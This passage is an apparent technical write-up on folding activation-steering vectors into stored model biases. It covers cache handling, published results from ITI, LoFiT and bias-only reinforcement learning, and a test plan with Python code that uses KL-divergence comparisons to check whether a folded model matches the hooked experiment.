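The third row matches ITI as Li and colleagues illustrate it. The fourth row matches the pyvene version of Honest LLaMA. For that row, the unedited model must also produce the first token of the answer, which must be appended to `ids` before calling `generate`.

Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 32 GB instead of 16 GB, although they differ in only 4,096 numbers that matter. The method suits systems that already run prefill and decoding on separate machines. The prefill machines can load the original checkpoint and the decoding machines the folded one, if the software accepts a cache from a different checkpoint. Folded models with different vectors can then share a prompt cache again.

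Such a system must not send generated text back through prefill. If a server runs out of memory, it may discard the cache of an unfinished request and later rebuild it with prefill. The unedited model would then process the partial answer along with the prompt, and the answer's tokens would lose their shift.

### Keeping only the first token or the system message unedited

The first two rows of the table describe a less demanding compromise. The cache for a fixed opening doesn't depend on the user's message, so the unedited model needs to compute it only once and can then be unloaded from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values take about 0.13 MB per token, or about 66 MB for a 500-token system message. Generation extends a cache in place, so a program should give each request its own copy.

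Restoring the first token helps mainly when an edit in an early layer has damaged the attention sink, because a vector added in the middle layers hardly changes that token's keys and values.

Restoring the system message could matter more. IBM's ITI example puts the same instruction before every question, telling the model to take the question literally and reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain. A stored bias would shift the activations at every token of that instruction. If the unedited model computes the cache for the instruction, the instruction keeps its original keys and values, while the question and answer still receive the edit.

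This doesn't guarantee that the model follows the instruction as it did before. The later tokens have shifted keys but the instruction's tokens don't, so attention can move towards or away from the instruction, as in the formula for response-only steering. The developer should therefore test the combination as a separate edit. The split should also fall at a boundary between tokens, such as a marker in the chat template, because otherwise the opening may be tokenized differently on its own.

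### Training the vector as a bias

A developer can also train a bias from the start, adding the vector at every token during training. The optimiser then fits the vector with the prompt and first token shifted as well as the response, so the training signal already includes any effect of the altered cache on the answer. Storing the vector as a bias afterwards doesn't change the model's behaviour.

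Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, applied this idea to ITI-style edits. They first trained scaling factors for all attention heads and kept the heads with the largest factors. Then they discarded the factors and trained one offset vector for each chosen head, on at most 500 examples. The offsets were the same at every token position, so the `o_proj` biases could store them.

Llama 2 7B answered 28.4% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions correctly without an edit, 33.4% with ITI and 58.1% with *LoFiT*. The choice of heads explains little of this difference, since *LoFiT* offsets trained on ITI's heads reached 57.1%. Offsets trained on randomly chosen heads reached 46.6%. In the chat version of the model, ITI lowered accuracy on MMLU from 40.3% to 37.3%, while accuracy with *LoFiT* was 40.5%. Training directly on true and false answers probably accounts for much of the improvement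 on TruthfulQA, so these results don't isolate the benefit of fitting a vector to all positions.

The 2024 post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a search for steering vectors that needs no examples of the desired behaviour. It adds a vector of fixed length as a bias on an early MLP's output and adjusts the vector's direction to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B work step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

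Another vector made Qwen-14B-Chat answer ambiguous questions as if they were about the game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to feed it raw fish in the game. It also wrongly recommended fish for taming wolves, although the unsteered model gave the right method when the question mentioned Minecraft. The bias shifts activations on the question's tokens as well as the answer's, which may partly explain why the model treated the questions as being about Minecraft.

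### How trained biases compare with full fine-tuning

The strongest evidence for this remedy comes from reinforcement learning. Besides the GSM8K results described earlier, *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports results for seven models that Sinii and colleagues trained on harder maths problems, again with one vector per layer. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks as above.

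| Model | No training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% |

In six of the seven models, the vectors did about as well as full fine-tuning. In the seventh, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they gave about 70% of the gain.

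These vectors also shift the first token in the earliest layers, before the attention sink forms. A hook vector made for other positions could damage the sink, but a trained vector is less likely to, because that would lower the reward during training.

Training only vectors saves memory but still takes a lot of compute. For Qwen2.5-14B, the optimiser's memory fell from 13.8 GB to 240 KB. But the model has to generate many answers to learn from, and the runs that Sinii and colleagues report took between 2.5 and 120 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

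In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained biases without needing correct answers. The biases were on `down_proj` in all 28 layers of several Qwen2.5 models, a total of 100,352 parameters. For each problem, the model generated several answers, and they rewarded those that agreed with the majority.

| Model and test | No training | Biases only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (MATH-500) | 45.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
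| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths (MATH-500) | 56.0% | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, diagrams (AI2D) | 73.6% | 78.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual logic (LogicVista) | 37.5% | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual maths (MathVista) | 61.6% | 65.4% | 62.6% |

Training on MATH-500 used the same 500 problems as the test, but not their solutions. The biases also raised accuracy on 4,500 other maths problems, from 46.3% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gains therefore don't depend on training on the test problems.

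A trained bias doesn't always transfer to a related model, even one with the same dimensions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.

### Why some trained biases fall short

Sinii and colleagues suspected that the main limitation was adding the same vector at every token. They tested this with LoRA, which trains a small change to a weight matrix. Applying LoRA to `down_proj` lets the added vector vary from token to token.

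| Accuracy on GSM8K after training on it | Vectors only | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |

LoRA closed most of the gap in the Qwen model and about 63% of it in Llama. Sinii and colleagues conclude that LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap", which overstates the Llama result. LoRA also has more parameters than the vectors, so this comparison can't show that variation between tokens is what helped.

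Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, separated the two explanations. They froze a model and trained vectors to imitate a version of it that reinforcement learning had improved. One vector per chosen layer, the same for all inputs and tokens, recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. Vectors in layers near the output did worse, so the researchers let the strength vary:

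$$h \rightarrow h + B\,\sigma(Ah).$$

In the simplest version, $B$ is a single direction and $\sigma(Ah)$ is a number that sets its strength at each token. This improved the results at all four late layers tested, while a control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not. Near the output, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1. The best edit there was therefore nearly off at some tokens and almost fully on at others, which an ordinary bias can't match because it adds the same vector at every token.

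The vectors also did much worse when the model being imitated had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a larger difference between the two models, which requires corrections that depend more on the input.

Adapting their method might also bring a folded edit closer to the tested one. One could freeze the original model and train biases to match the next-token probabilities of the model with its response-only hook. The biases would still shift activations on the prompt, but they would be trained to imitate the tested behaviour as closely as possible. This should work best when the hook changes the model only slightly. It seems to be untested for steering hooks, so the trained biases would need the same checks as any other folded vector.

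Measuring the gradient for a bias at each candidate layer can help with choosing a layer before training. Vakada and colleagues compared biases at nine single layers, all with the same number of parameters. The squared length of each bias's gradient predicted how much training would help, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Computing the gradients takes far less time than nine full training runs.

### A test plan

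Three comparisons can show how a folded model differs from the experiment behind it. Each sets the folded model against the original model with a different hook:

1. A hook that steers every token.
2. The hook from the original test.
3. A hook that steers every token except the first.

All of them need the same prompts, scoring method and generation settings. Steering papers often differ in all three, and *SteeringControl* (2025) notes that they also use different datasets and definitions of the target behaviours. A published score therefore can't replace rerunning the original hook.

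The first measure is again the KL divergence between next-token probabilities on the same text. The model with the original hook generates an answer to each prompt, and every version then runs on the prompt and that answer. A single pass gives the same probabilities as generating the answer token by token. In the code below, `ids` holds the prompt and the answer, and `n_prompt` is the length of the prompt.

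```python
def steer_from(start):
    def hook(module, args, output):
        is_tuple = isinstance(output, tuple)
        h = (output[0] if is_tuple else output).clone()
        h[:, start:] += shift.to(h)
        return (h,) + output[1:] if is_tuple else h
    return hook

def answer_logprobs(path, start=None):
    model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
        path, dtype=torch.float32)
    if start is not None:
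        model.model.layers[k].register_forward_hook(
            steer_from(start))
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(ids).logits[0, n_prompt - 1:-1]
    return logits.log_softmax(-1)

folded = answer_logprobs("llama-steered")
for start in (0, n_prompt, 1):        # the three hooks, in order
    hooked = answer_logprobs(name, start)
    kl = (hooked.exp() * (hooked - folded)).sum(-1)
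    print(start, kl.mean(), kl.max())
```

The second value of `start` is correct only if the original hook began with the first generated token. If the original hook also steered the last prompt token, `start` should be `n_prompt - 1`. If the original test used a different strength, the second hook must use that strength.

A KL divergence is hard to judge by itself, so it helps to compare it with the divergence caused by steering. Suppose the hooked model from the original test has an average divergence of 0.50 from the unsteered model. A divergence of 0.01 from the folded model would then be a small mismatch, while 0.40 would mean that the folded model is almost as far from the hooked model as the unsteered model is.

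The next measure is the score for the target behaviour on newly generated answers. Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering often works on average but its effect varies between samples, so the comparison should be prompt by prompt. If folding raises the score by 20 points on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the other half, the averages are equal although the models behave differently. Pairing the scores also reduces noise. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 20 points in the differences, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about 2.8 points.

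The last measures cover side effects, such as accuracy on unrelated tasks, coherence and repetition. The prompts should include long documents, earlier turns and system messages that conflict with the vector, because steering the prompt is most likely to matter in these cases.

| Hook | Expected result | What a larger difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | Only rounding error | A folding mistake, such as a wrong layer or a missing bias |
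| The original hook | Depends on the vector and the prompts | Steering the extra tokens changes the behaviour |
| Every token except the first | Almost no difference for a vector in the middle layers | The edit has changed the first token enough to affect the answer |

The logit test described earlier should come first, because until the folded model passes it, the other two comparisons can't separate the effect of the prompt from an error in the file.

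If the second comparison shows a difference, the original score no longer describes the model. The difference isn't necessarily bad, since steering all tokens worked better in the experiments by Herbster and colleagues. To find the cause, one can raise `start` from 0 to just past the first token, then past the system message, then past the user's message. If the results move close to the original hook's once `start` passes the system message, an unedited cache for that message may be enough. If the folded model shows the right behaviour but too much of it on nearly every prompt, the obvious first step is to lower the strength.

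The third comparison can go wrong when several prompts run together, because IBM's example, like many programs, pads shorter prompts on the left, so position zero may hold padding instead of the BOS token. Running one prompt at a time avoids this. If the comparison shows a clear difference for a vector in the middle layers, the calculation about RMSNorm doesn't hold for that model, and the next step is to measure the length of its first token's residual stream. A difference is less surprising after an edit in the early layers, and restoring the first token's original keys and values will show whether they caused it.
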